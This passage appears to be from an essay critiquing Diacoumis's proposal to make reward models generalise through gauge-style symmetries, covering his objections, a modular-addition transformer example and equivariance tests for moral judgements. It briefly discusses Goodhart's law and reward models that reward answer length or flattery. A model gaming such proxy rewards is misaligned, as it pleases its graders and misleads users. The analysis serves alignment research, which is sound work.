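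He also hopes that the symmetry would produce conservation laws that hold in unfamiliar situations. In physics, such laws hold everywhere because the fields obey their equations of motion everywhere. A reward model fitted to a finite set of texts has no comparable guarantee on other texts.

Diacoumis raises five objections to his own proposal. One is that he is claiming a universal moral theory, and he replies that he hasn't specified the symmetry group. Another is that moral frameworks may be too different to share any invariant, in which case he says the reward function wouldn't generalise and designers should discard it. He accepts that nobody knows which symmetries are correct, but suggests that phrases with similar meanings should receive similar moral evaluations. He isn't sure how to implement the proposal, but expects it to need a penalty like the one in invariant risk minimisation.

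The fifth objection is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking a goal once someone optimises for the measure. Diacoumis admits he hasn't given this enough thought. He hopes proxy rewards will be more brittle than true ones, so that their lack of invariance would reveal them. But a reward for length doesn't depend on any moral framework, so it would pass a test of invariance between frameworks.

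A commenter suggested comparing the proposal with Eric Weinstein's use of gauge theory in economics and with Timothy Nguyen's criticism of it. Diacoumis takes two objections from that criticism. One is that the formalism may be valid but trivial, because the same theory could be stated without it. He replies that current reward functions are unlikely to be trivially invariant, since respectable moral frameworks disagree about some statements.

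That reply doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose one framework scores a white lie +2 and another scores it −2. A connection that multiplies the second score by −1 makes the scores match. If the connection can use a different multiplier for every text, it can make any two frameworks' scores match on every text, provided that no score is zero. The requirement therefore excludes no set of nonzero moral judgements unless the connection is restricted.

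The other objection is that no connection is canonical, meaning that no natural choice would capture true moral behaviour. In the white-lie example, the scores alone don't show whether to reverse the second one. Diacoumis agrees that this is hard, but argues that the difficulty is a useful diagnostic, because a reward function without canonical invariants won't generalise robustly. However, running the test would first require a justified connection.

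### Rotating embeddings and changing inputs

Diacoumis also argues from small transformers that learn modular addition. They first memorise their training examples and later learn an algorithm that works on new ones. In a simplified version, the network represents each number as an angle, adds the two input angles, and gives a candidate answer c the score

cos(ω(a + b − c)),

where ω is the angle between neighbouring numbers. According to Diacoumis, rotating the embeddings by an arbitrary angle θ leaves the score the same, which makes it gauge invariant.

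Rotating both input embeddings by θ adds 2θ to the sum of their angles. On a 12-hour clock, neighbouring numbers are 30° apart, so 3 and 4 have angles of 90° and 120°. These add up to 210°, the angle for 7. If we rotate both inputs by 30°, the sum becomes 270°, the angle for 9. This change is correct because the rotated inputs now represent 4 and 5, so an invariant score would give the wrong answer.

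The score stays the same only if the output side also turns by 2θ, so that 270° now stands for 7. The same kind of compensating redefinition is possible in a network that has only memorised its training examples, so the symmetry can't explain why one network generalises and another doesn't.

Invariance under a change to the input is more informative. Adding k to one number and subtracting it from the other leaves the sum the same, so 3 + 4 and 5 + 2 must have the same answer. A network that has only memorised the answer to 3 + 4 can give a different answer to 5 + 2. For addition modulo 113, there are 12,769 ordered pairs of inputs, so there are 113¹²⁷⁶⁹ ways to assign answers to them. Only 113¹¹³ of those assignments are invariant under the change. Once we require invariance, one correct example for each of the 113 possible sums determines every other answer.

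In the running example, the corresponding requirement is counterfactual invariance to b. Of the readouts that fit the training data, only (1, 0) satisfies this requirement. The network can't satisfy it by redefining its coordinates, but the designer still has to know that b should not matter.

*Alignment from equivariance* proposes a related test for moral principles, which checks whether a language model commutes with a moral equivalence. Changing the prompt and then running the model should give the same result as running the model and then making the corresponding change to its answer. For example, if someone swaps the names of two people in a dispute, the model's judgement should swap them too, so a model that favours one name would fail the test.

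Diacoumis's suggestion about phrases with similar meanings is also about changes to the input and doesn't need a connection or a gauge field. If a reward model gives the same score to short and long paraphrases of an answer, it can't reward length alone. It could still reward flattery, because a faithful paraphrase of a flattering answer is also flattering.
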